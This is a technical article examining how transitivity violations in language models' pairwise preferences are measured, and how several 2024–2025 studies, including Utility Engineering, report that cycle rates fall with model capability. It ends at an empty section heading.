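# How often language models' preferences violate transitivity, and whether the rate falls with scale

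## What transitivity is and what a cycle rate measures

An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Decision theorists commonly treat transitivity as a minimum requirement of rational choice, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether people and animals meet it. Researchers now test large language models for it too. They show a model two options, record which one it picks, repeat this for many pairs, and count how often three choices form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known of these studies, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that cycles become rare as models become more capable, and took this as evidence that coherent value systems emerge in them. How much a low count can prove depends on what it measures, and most of the relevant theory is much older than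 language models.

### Preference, ranking and utility

In ordinary use, a preference is a person's comparative evaluation of two things, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses the word in a weaker sense, to mean only that a model's choices look as if an ordering of the options had produced them. It makes no claim about what happens inside the model. This weaker sense is enough for stating the axioms, because they constrain the pattern of comparisons and not its cause.

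Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one of them or is indifferent, meaning that the chooser finds them equally good. Someone who cannot say whether destroying the pyramids of Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but does not consider them equally bad either, has incomplete preferences. A chooser whose preferences are both complete and transitive can rank all the options, possibly with ties.

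On a finite set of options, those two axioms are exactly what it takes for a utility function to exist. A utility function gives every option a number, so that of any two options the preferred one has the higher number. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* proves the result with a simple construction: score each option by how many options, itself included, it is at least as good as. With A over B over C the scores are 3, 2 and 1. The scores 300, 2 and 1 would represent the same preferences, and so would any other numbers in the same order, which is why economists call such a function ordinal. It carries no information about the size of the gaps. (Mazeika and colleagues describe utility as fixed up to shifting and rescaling, which would make the gaps meaningful. That stronger property needs preferences over lotteries, and a ranking alone does not supply it.)

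No utility function can represent a cycle, because it would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible. Decision theorists also have a more practical argument against cycles, the money pump, whose basic idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. For example, a stamp collector might prefer stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay a dealer 10 cents for any swap to a preferred stamp. Starting with A, the collector pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original stamp and 30 cents less. The dealer can repeat this indefinitely. The argument assumes that the collector can combine stamps and money in one bargain, and that, however much the collector has already paid, some further sum is always worth paying for the next swap.

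### Forced choices and triads

Experimenters seldom ask for a whole ranking. They use forced choice, which shows two options and requires the respondent to pick one, with no way to say "neither" or "equal". Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, label them A and B, ask which one the model would prefer, and tell it to respond with the letter only. Regenwetter (2010) notes of the human version that respondents must choose on every trial and cannot express indifference, so the instructions impose completeness and only transitivity remains to test. People tend to comply. Davidson and Marschak (1958) report in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that in their own experiment "All subjects were docile." Language models are less compliant. According to Chawla and colleagues, they frequently refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical situations, and may state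 that they are picking at random.

Forced choice can also record strict preferences where there are none. If each coffee cup in a row holds one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but a forced-choice experiment will still record a winner for every neighbouring pair.

The recorded answers form a directed graph in which each option is a point and an arrow runs from the chosen option to the rejected one. If every pair has exactly one arrow, mathematicians call the graph a tournament, after round-robin competitions. Three options and the three arrows between them make a triad. Each comparison can go two ways, so a triad has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible results. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) sorts these into two kinds. In six of them, one option wins twice, another once and the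 third never, which gives a ranking. In the other two, each option wins once and the arrows form a cycle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. A chooser who tosses a coin for every pair therefore produces cycles in 25% of triads on average.

Cycles can be longer than three, but if every pair has been compared, any longer cycle implies a cyclic triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step reduces a cycle of any length to a triad, so a tournament is transitive if and only if it contains no cyclic triad. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) gives this as the reason the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith used the number of cyclic triads as their basic measure of inconsistency. If an experimenter asked only the four questions in the example,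 the graph would contain a cycle but no complete triad, so a count of cyclic triads would miss it.

With n options there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads, or 4 for four options and 20.7 million for the 500 that Mazeika and colleagues used. When every pair has an answer, the cycles can be counted from each option's number of wins, without checking every triad. Each transitive triad has exactly one option that beats the other two, and an option with s wins does so in s(s − 1)/2 triads. Summing this over the options gives the number of transitive triads, and the remaining triads are cycles. For example, four options with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins have 3 + 1 = 4 transitive triads and no cycles, while four with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins have 1 + 1 = 2 transitive triads and two cycles.

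Two is also the most cycles that four options allow. *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) gives the general maximum as (n³ − n)/24 cycles for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n. As a share of all triads, this maximum falls from 100% with three options to 50% with five and 25.2% with 500. In a large set, the 25% expected from coin tosses is therefore very close to the maximum, and a cycle rate can barely exceed chance.

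The number of cycles also isn't a good measure of how far a set of choices is from a ranking. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a chooser who, with one exception, prefers higher-numbered shapes to lower-numbered ones on a scale from 0 to 101. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, there is one cycle, but if it is preferring 0 to 101, each of the 100 shapes in between forms a cycle with those two. In both cases, reversing one answer would turn the choices into a ranking.

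### Choosers who do not always answer alike

People who face the same pair of options twice often choose differently the second time. Language models do too, partly because they normally generate answers by random sampling and partly because wording and order sway them. Davidson and Marschak noted that a theorist could dismiss every deviation as the subject's error. A theorist could also treat every reversal, and every cycle, as a sign of indifference, but they expected that indifference would then turn up almost everywhere. They instead explored putting probabilities of choice into the axioms themselves.

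Write P(xy) for the probability that a chooser picks x when the options are x and y. Under forced choice, P(xy) + P(yx) = 1. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that

if P(xy) ≥ 1/2 and P(yz) ≥ 1/2, then P(xz) ≥ 1/2.

In the same circumstances, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(xz) to be at least as large as the larger of P(xy) and P(yz). Suppose a chooser picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If it picks A over C 70% of the time, both weak and strong transitivity hold. If it does so 55% of the time, only weak transitivity holds. If it does so 40% of the time, neither holds, and the choices form a majority cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A majority cycle does not prove that the chooser's preferences were cyclic at any one time. Regenwetter and colleagues show that a chooser who switches among several transitive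 rankings can also produce one.

Two standard models turn scores for the options into choice probabilities. The older comes from the psychology of perception. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), supposed that the impression an item makes on an observer, say the excellence of a handwriting specimen, fluctuates from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and that the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. A model of this type, in which a randomly varying score decides each choice, is a random utility model. If option x has mean score μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the scores of different options vary independently, then

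P(xy) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Mazeika and colleagues fit this Thurstonian model with a separate mean and variance for each option. Thurstone's own simplest version, Case V, gives all options the same variance.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one fixed score β and sets the log odds of a choice equal to the difference between the scores:

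log[ P(xy) / P(yx) ] = β(x) − β(y).

*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) credits the Bradley–Terry model to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and mentions a similar model by Zermelo from 1929. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) collects the lines of reasoning that lead to the formula. For many purposes, the choice between the Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models hardly matters. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 69.2% of the time, and the equal-variance Thurstonian model predicts 69.4%.

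Both models satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, because the option with the higher score or mean wins at least half the time. Bradley–Terry also satisfies the strong condition, as does every model that adds independent, identically distributed noise to fixed scores, which is how Chawla and colleagues define random utility models. A Thurstonian model with unequal variances can violate it. For example, if A has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, then A beats B 57% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. The means still rank the options A, B, C, so a violation of the strong condition does not by itself show that a chooser lacks a single ranking.

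Choices that never vary cause a different problem. Davidson and Marschak pointed out that people always take 6 cents over 5 cents and always take a large sum over nothing, so a utility scale built from choice probabilities would have to make the two differences in utility equal. Likewise, if a language model gives the same answer on every repetition, we can tell which option it ranks higher but not by how much.

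### How often single answers form a cycle

Suppose an experimenter asks about each pair in a triad once, and the three answers are independent. They form a cycle in one direction if the chooser picks x over y, y over z and z over x, which happens with probability P(xy)P(yz)P(zx). They form a cycle in the other direction with probability P(yx)P(zy)P(xz). The two events exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

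P(cycle) = P(xy)P(yz)P(zx) + P(yx)P(zy)P(xz).

If every probability is 0.5, each product is 0.125 and the sum is the familiar 25%.

A chooser can rank A over B over C but not always choose accordingly. If it picks A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.7, the two possible cycles have probabilities 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108 and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.112, so the cycle rate is 22%.

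A more decisive chooser with the same ranking picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.99. The cycle where it picks A over B, B over C and C over A has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081. The reverse cycle has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the total probability of a cycle is 1.8%.

Both choosers satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and in that sense both are perfectly transitive. They differ only in decisiveness, meaning how far their choice probabilities lie from 50–50. Yet their cycle rates differ by a factor of twelve, and the hesitant chooser's rate is just three percentage points below that of random choice. If a small model behaved like the hesitant chooser and a large model like the decisive one, the cycle rate would fall steeply with size even though both models had a ranking. A falling cycle rate therefore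 does not by itself show that a ranking has appeared. This could happen with real models, because Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models are more decisive.

A chooser can give the same answer every time it sees a pair and still have a high cycle rate. If it settled each pair with a single coin toss and always repeated the result, on average a quarter of its triads would be cycles. A rate near 1% across a large set of options is therefore good evidence of something close to a ranking, provided that the ranking reflects the options and not the way the experimenter presented them. High rates are ambiguous, because the chooser may have no ranking or may have one that it follows inconsistently.

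### What every measurement has to fix

The cycle rate depends heavily on which options are compared. Three neighbouring cups in the row of sweetened coffees would give a cycle rate near 25%, while three cups from far apart in the row would give almost none. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) derives this effect for a Bradley–Terry chooser and options equally spaced along a scale. A cycle needs either one upset between the extremes of the triad or two upsets between neighbours, and its probability shrinks exponentially as the extremes move apart. Nearly all cycles therefore come from options that are close in rank. As the set grows, the expected number of cycles rises in proportion to the number of options, while the number of triads rises with the cube of that number. Once the set is large, doubling it cuts the cycle rate to about a quarter, even if the chooser stays the same. Cycle rates from sets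 of different size or spacing are therefore not directly comparable.

The experimenter also has to choose which pairs to ask about. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, and Chawla and colleagues asked about all of them. With 500 options there are 124,750 pairs, and most researchers would rather sample. Random sampling keeps the mix of close and distant pairs. The adaptive procedure that Mazeika and colleagues use to fit utilities selects pairs whose estimated scores are close, and triads made up of such pairs would cycle more often than triads drawn at random.

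The order of the options matters because of position bias, a tendency to choose the first or second option shown regardless of its content. A model that always chose the first option would look perfectly transitive if the experimenter always presented options in the order of one fixed list, but its preferences would look random if the experimenter randomized the order for each question. Researchers commonly guard against this with order averaging, in which they ask each question in both orders and pool the answers.

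Pooling answers can produce ties even under forced choice, because the answers may split evenly. Researchers can drop the tied pairs, break the ties at random or keep them, but if they keep them they must decide what counts as a violation. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that ties allow new kinds of inconsistent triad. In one kind, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. In another, A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C. Counting only strict cycles misses all the new kinds. With four options, allowing ties raises the largest possible number of inconsistent triads from two to four.

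A study that asks each question only once can count only cycles among single answers. If it repeats each question, it can draw an arrow from the more frequent choice to the less frequent one and count majority cycles. These arrows form what Maas and colleagues call the majority preference relation. The table applies the cycle formula to four choosers, first with one answer per pair and then with the majority of 11 independent answers.

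| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycles, single answers | Cycles, majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| Hesitant, with a ranking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 22% | 10% |
| Decisive, with a ranking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.8% | almost 0% |
| Hesitant, with a majority cycle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 28% | 44% |

When each pair is asked about only once, the three indecisive choosers have cycle rates within six percentage points of one another, although one has a ranking, one has a cycle and one has neither. Taking the majority answer over repeated questions distinguishes them. With 101 answers per pair, the hesitant ranker's rate drops below 0.1%, while the coin-tosser's stays at 25% no matter how many answers are collected. This method needs many more questions and loses some information, since a 51% majority and a 99% majority count as the same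 preference.

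## Two consistency tests from 2024

Two research groups looked for cycles in language models' choices in 2024, before Mazeika and colleagues did, using exam answers, summaries, documents and story events as options. Both reported transitivity as a percentage, but they counted different things, so their scores need converting before they can be compared with each other or with a cycle rate.

### Every pair in both orders

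Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, tested five models on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They used 20 questions from each subject, 1,140 in all, and set the temperature to zero, so that each model gave its most probable answer. For each question, the model compared the four possible answers two at a time, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 12 comparisons.

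The results go into a four-by-four matrix. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the model chose the first option when it saw answer i followed by answer j, and −1 if it chose the second. The entry in row j and column i records the same pair in the opposite order. A model that prefers answer i in either order will choose the first option once and the second option once, so the two entries will differ. If they are equal, the model chose the same position both times and its choices were inconsistent. The asymmetry score is the share of pairs whose entries differ. The name comes from order theory, in which strict preference is asymmetric because preferring A to B rules out preferring B to A. Higher scores mean more consistent choices, and choosing at random gives about 50%.

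GPT-4o scored 67.1%, so it contradicted itself on about a third of the pairs. A contradictory pair gives no single arrow for the graph, and including both answers would create a two-option cycle. Zhao and colleagues therefore split the matrix along its diagonal. The upper triangle holds the six comparisons that showed the earlier-listed answer first, and the lower triangle holds the six that showed it second. Each triangle has exactly one choice per pair, which makes it a tournament, and they scored the transitivity of each separately. The asymmetry score is still needed because a model that always chose the first option would look perfectly transitive in both triangles.

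| Model | Transitivity, average | Transitivity, upper triangle | Transitivity, lower triangle | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 96.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 76.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 94.4 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 67.1 |
| Random choices | 59.4 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 49.9 |

Zhao and colleagues do not explain the random baseline of 59.4%. It can't be the share of triads without a cycle, which would be 75%, or the share of questions whose four answers form a ranking, which would be 37.5%. It does match the average share of two-step chains that close. A two-step chain is a pair of choices such as A over B and B over C, and it closes if the model also chooses A over C. Six choices among four options can come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways:

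- In 24 of them the options form a ranking, and every chain closes.
- In 16 there is one cyclic triad, and half the chains close.
- In the other 24 there are two cyclic triads, and a quarter of the chains close.

The average is (24 × 100% + 16 × 50% + 24 × 25%) / 64 = 59.4%.

If that is how the scores work, they translate into approximate cycle rates. A question's score falls by 50 points if one of its four triads is cyclic and by 75 if two are, so the cycle rate must lie between half and two-thirds of the points lost. That means 5–7% of triads are cyclic for GPT-4o and 2–4% for the other four models. Zhao and colleagues call the models' transitivity "poor" in one place and "moderate" in another, which seems harsh when coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of triads.

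The choice of MMLU also complicates the result. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so a model that always prefers the correct answer can only produce a cycle among the wrong ones. If it chose at random between each pair of wrong answers, it would still score 87.5%, not far below GPT-4o's 89.1%. A model could therefore score in this range by knowing the correct answer, without ranking the others. The authors concede that questions with a predetermined answer are an imperfect test of preference.

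The study provides little evidence about scale, because its open models all have at least 70 billion parameters. Only the two Qwen models can be compared within a family. The larger one was barely more transitive (96.9% against 96.3%) but gave contradictory answers much less often when the order changed. Across families, GPT-4o had the lowest scores in the table, although it ranked the correct answer first more often than any other model. It also did best on a different consistency test, in which the models ranked all four answers from best to worst and then from worst to best. GPT-4o's two lists matched for 44.6% of questions, compared with 28–34% for the others.

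### Subsets of K items

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Evaluating and Improving Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wanted a measure that would work for any number of items. They later published the work at a 2025 machine-learning conference under the title *Aligning with Logic* (2025). Their measure, s_tran(K), is the share of K-item subsets whose choices contain no cycle:

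s_tran(K) = (sampled subsets of K items without a cycle) / (all sampled subsets of K items).

To compute it, they take each pair in one fixed order and draw an arrow from the item the model chooses with probability of at least 1/2 to the other item. They then sample up to 1,000 random subsets of K items and check each for cycles with a standard search algorithm. The algorithm follows the arrows from item to item, backing up at dead ends, until it has visited every item. If an arrow leads back to an item on the current path, there is a cycle.

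The search also finds cycles of more than three items, but that only matters if some comparisons are missing. In the main experiments every pair had an answer, so K changes only the number of triads that must all be free of cycles, which is one when K is 3, four when K is 4 and ten when K is 5.

The score that random choices would get therefore depends heavily on K. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs among K items, and each can go two ways, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) possible results. Only K! of them are rankings. (Liu and colleagues print the number of possible results as 2^K, but for five items that would be 32, fewer than the 120 rankings.) The chance that random choices contain no cycle is

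K! / 2^(K(K−1)/2).

| Items (K) | Possible results | Rankings | Chance of no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |

A score of 75% would therefore be no better than chance with three items but far above it with five. Liu and colleagues plotted s_tran(K) for several values of K and found that real models' scores also fell as K grew, while the gaps between models widened. Models that did well with three items rarely did badly with five, so K affects the scores more than it affects how the models rank.

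Both 2024 studies tested the same version of GPT-3.5. It scored 94.4% in Zhao and colleagues' test and 82.5% on Liu and colleagues' summary task, where K was five, but comparing these scores directly can be misleading. A five-item subset with a cycle has between one and five cyclic triads out of ten. If 17.5% of subsets contain a cycle, between 1.8% and 8.8% of triads are cyclic. Zhao and colleagues' score implies a rate of about 3–4%, which is within that range, so GPT-3.5 may have been equally transitive in both experiments.

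Fixing K gives every set of items the same chance level. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes comparisons between sets of different sizes fair, but it does so only partly, because the spacing of the items still matters.

### Scores by model and task

Liu and colleagues chose three tasks that differ in subjectivity. In the first, models judged which of two summaries of a text was more coherent, with 16 summaries for each of 100 texts. In the second, they judged which of two documents was more relevant to a question, with 20 documents for each of 21 questions. In the third, they judged which of two events in a short story came later, using 70 stories with at least seven events each. Ten models did each task twice, once answering directly and once writing out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives s_tran(5) in percent.

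| Model | Summaries, direct | Documents, direct | Events, direct | Summaries, reasoning | Documents, reasoning | Events, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88.3 | 68.1 | 88.4 | 42.6 | 50.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.6 | 88.2 | 95.3 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 73.0 | 88.2 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.1 | 90.5 | 95.9 | 64.7 | 64.9 | 66.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 87.8 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 69.3 |
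| Phi-3-mini | 92.8 | 92.5 | 97.2 | 67.9 | 61.2 | 81.2 |
| Phi-3-medium | 96.2 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 89.0 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8 | 89.9 | 96.0 | 74.0 | 89.9 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.5 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.8 | 79.4 | 94.2 | 81.6 |

All the scores are well above the 11.7% expected by chance. With direct answers, most models did best on the events, perhaps because the order of events is more objective than the coherence of a summary. But more transitive models were hardly more likely to agree with human annotators (the correlation was below 0.05 on every task). A model could also be highly transitive and still be swayed by the order of presentation. Mistral-7B scored 95.1% on the summaries but kept its choice for only 59.9% of pairs when the order was reversed.

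Two families in the table come in two sizes. With direct answers, the larger model was more transitive in four of six comparisons. These were documents and events for Llama-2 (13B against 7B), and summaries and documents for Phi-3 (medium against mini). With reasoning, the larger model was more transitive in all six, although the two Phi-3 models were only 0.2 points apart on events. This is modest evidence that transitivity improves with size. The biggest gap with direct answers, 20 points between the Llama-2 models on documents, comes from only 21 questions, and sampling more subsets of the same documents can't make up for having so few.

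Reasoning lowered the score in 29 of 30 cases. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on documents, where the score stayed the same. For Llama-2-7B on events, it fell from 88.4% to 40.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text changes the standard the model applies from one pair to the next. Random sampling may also contribute, because a model that writes a different argument each time can reach a different answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more intransitivity with reasoning than without, even though reasoning made the judgements more accurate.

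Training can make a model's preferences more transitive without changing its size. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on human comparisons of summaries after deliberately reversing 10% of the labels, and its s_tran(5) on new examples rose from 81.1% to 91.9%. The score reached 95.4% when they first estimated a ranking from the same noisy labels and then trained the model on comparisons consistent with that ranking. The total gain of about 14 points is larger than most of the gaps between small and large models answering directly. If developers train their larger models on more or cleaner comparisons, a trend with size could partly reflect the training.

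### What later researchers kept

Most later researchers went back to triads, but *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) kept larger subsets. The researchers had models judge other models' responses and reported results for subsets of four and five, arguing that three responses gave too few triads to tell the judges apart. They asked about every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the answers conflicted. A subset counted as a violation if it contained a cycle or an inconsistent pattern of ties. Going from four responses to five roughly doubled the violation rate for Llama-3.1-70B, from 7.2% to 15.2%, and for GPT-4o, from 11.7% to 24.3%. With five responses, the rate fell with size among the Llama models, from 54.7% at 3 billion parameters to 37.0% at 8 billion and 15.2% at 70 billion. But the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model was more consistent than the 27-billion-parameter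 one.

Most of those violations came from ties. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) also recorded conflicting answers as ties. Six models compared texts from two collections, one of reading passages and one of student essays, and the rate of strict cycles was 0.0% in all 12 combinations of model and collection. Other violations affected between 3.6% and 29.3% of triads. In each of three model families, the larger model had fewer of these violations on both collections, but the violation rate correlated strongly (0.93) with how often a model changed its answer when the order of the texts changed. In this experiment, then, larger models mainly became less sensitive to order, and the cycle rate could not fall with scale because even the smallest model had no cycles.

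Later designs differ most in how they handle presentation order. Mazeika and colleagues replaced benchmark items with descriptions of outcomes and pooled the two orders into one probability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) randomized the order and estimated position bias separately. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) keeps the older division into two scores, one for answers that change with the order and one for departures from a single ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closest to scoring one triangle at a time. It tested each presentation order separately and found that averaging over orders and sets of questions could produce a ranking that appeared in none of the individual sets.

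The counting method also changed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scores a triad only if its first two choices form a chain. Zhao and colleagues seem to have done much the same, although random choices would then score 50% instead of 59.4%. Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity instead of counting cycles.

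## The 2025 finding that cycles become rarer in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues released *Utility Engineering* in February 2025 and published a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer. These questions have no correct answer, unlike the exam questions Zhao and colleagues had used.

### Outcomes, questions and models

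The options were short descriptions of 500 outcomes. Some outcomes happen to the model, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $10 or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others happen to the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each prompt showed two outcomes and allowed only the answers "A" and "B".

For each pair of outcomes, the researchers collected ten answers with the outcomes in one order and ten in the other. They sampled at a temperature of 1, so the model chose each letter with the probability it assigned to that letter. An outcome's choice probability was the share of the 20 answers that favoured it. If a model always answers "A", pooling the two orders gives a 50–50 split, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

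Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have taken about 2.5 million answers per model. They asked about 8,965 pairs, or 7.2% of the total, which still took some 179,000 answers. They chose the pairs adaptively:

1. Ask about 500 random pairs, arranged so that each outcome appears in two of them.
2. Fit the Thurstonian model to the answers.
3. Among the pairs not yet asked, pick up to 500 that have similar fitted means and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far. By default, a pair must be in the lowest 10% on the difference in means and the lowest 20% on the number of comparisons.
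4. Ask about these pairs, refit the model, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Mazeika and colleagues prefer close pairs because the answers to them are hard to predict and so provide more information. They report that this procedure gives more accurate utilities than the same number of random pairs. The final fit has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

The text describes a sample of 18 open models and five proprietary ones, but the appendix of the NeurIPS version lists 28 open models. The 18 are probably the open models in a chart comparing different models' utilities, which range from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Llama 3.1 405B. The chart also includes three OpenAI models, and the two other proprietary models on the appendix's list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, bring the total to 23.

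### Cycles, decisiveness and utility fit

To measure transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues drew random triads from each model's preference graph and computed the probability of a cycle. They plotted the base-10 logarithm of this probability against the model's MMLU accuracy and found a correlation of −78.7%. The labels on the vertical axis run from −0.6 (25%, the rate expected from coin tosses) down to −2 (1%). They write that the cycle rate falls below 1% for the largest models.

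If the 23 models were independent, a correlation of this size would have a 95% confidence interval of about −55% to −91%. The true uncertainty is larger because the models are not independent, with Llama and Qwen2.5 models probably making up 15 of them. Even so, the trend is unlikely to be an accident of which models were tested.

Models with higher MMLU accuracy were also more decisive. Decisiveness was measured by a model's average confidence, which is the share of the 20 answers for each pair that went to the more frequent choice, averaged over all pairs. The correlation between average confidence and MMLU accuracy was 80.0% in the February version of the paper and 87.3% in the NeurIPS version.

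The 2025 paper treats rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but acknowledges that a model could be confident about an arbitrary set of choices. It uses the cycle count as evidence against this, since arbitrary but fixed choices would form cycles in about 25% of triads.

The utilities also fitted better in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the more frequent choice for random pairs kept out of the fitting. This accuracy had a correlation of 75.6% with MMLU accuracy. In February, they had instead measured cross-entropy loss, which is high when the fitted utilities give low probability to the model's actual choices, and found a correlation of −76.7%. The newer measure is a better test of fit because cross-entropy loss is also high when a model's choices are hard to predict. A model that picks one outcome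 60% of the time has a high loss even if the fit is perfect.

For comparison, they also fitted utilities to random answers, with "A" and "B" equally likely. The table shows the results next to those for GPT-4o. The last row converts the logarithms into percentages.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities | 92.0% | 50.3% |
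| Log probability of a cycle | −1.61 | −0.484 |
| Cycle rate, if the logarithm is base 10 | 2.5% | 33% |

The average confidence for random answers is above 50% because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. On average, 58.8% of the tosses land on the more common side, which is almost exactly the reported figure. An average confidence just under 60% therefore indicates no decisiveness.

### Cycle rates that do not match the text

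GPT-4o had the highest MMLU accuracy of the 21 models in the comparison chart, but its cycle rate of 2.5% is well above the 1% stated in the text for the largest models. The statement could still be true of other models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Grok 2. The 33% rate for random answers is harder to explain, because it should be 25%. Assuming natural logarithms doesn't resolve either discrepancy, since 2.5% and 33% would become 20% and 62%.

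Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The random baseline would have to use about 120 triads or fewer for 33% to fall within two standard errors of 25%, and that is a very small sample given how easy random answers are to generate.

Ties are a better candidate. Twenty coin tosses split 10–10 about 17.6% of the time, so many triads of random answers include a tied pair. The expected rate of violations then depends on how the researchers treat ties:

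| Treatment of ties | Rate for random answers | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Count only strict cycles, but keep triads with ties in the total | 14.0% | −0.85 |
| Break ties at random, or drop triads that contain one | 25.0% | −0.60 |
| Also count triads where A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C | 31.9% | −0.50 |
| Count every pattern that no ranking with ties allows | 39.6% | −0.40 |

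If a chain that ends in a tie counts as a violation, the chance level is 31.9%, close to the published 33%. This match is only suggestive, but if the study did count ties this way, its correct chance level is about 32%, and GPT-4o's 2.5% includes some ties as well as true cycles.

A simpler explanation for the mismatch between 2.5% and "below 1%" is that the paper may combine two analyses with slightly different rules. The plot and the statement about the largest models may come from the original analysis, and the values for GPT-4o and random answers from a newer one. Those two values appear only in the NeurIPS version, whereas the correlation of −78.7% is the same as in the February version, even though several other correlations changed.

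### The missing description of the triads

Both versions refer readers to Appendix C for how triads were sampled, but the appendix doesn't describe the triads in either version. It covers robustness checks in the February version and the study's limitations in the NeurIPS version. Readers would have to find the sampling method in the code, which the researchers released separately. Besides the treatment of ties, at least two other choices could change the results considerably.

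One question is how the paper treated pairs that the model was never asked to compare. If the 8,965 sampled pairs were random, they would complete only about 7,700 of the 20.7 million possible triads. The real number is probably larger because the procedure favours pairs that are close in utility, but the extra triads consist of outcomes that are close together. This would inflate the cycle rate of a model with a ranking but lower the rate of one that answers at random. If random answers happen to favour A over B and B over C, the fit places A and C far apart, so the procedure is less likely to sample the pair that could complete a cycle. Adaptive sampling therefore can't explain why the random rate is above 25%.

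Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional last step that adds artificial answers, called pseudolabels, for unasked pairs when the fitted model predicts the result with high confidence. Pseudolabels all come from a single ranking, so three of them can never form a cycle, and including them would make any model look more transitive. It is unclear from the paper whether the main experiments used this step.

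The other choice is whether to count cycles among single answers or majority cycles. "The probability of a cycle" could mean either.

### Capability and size

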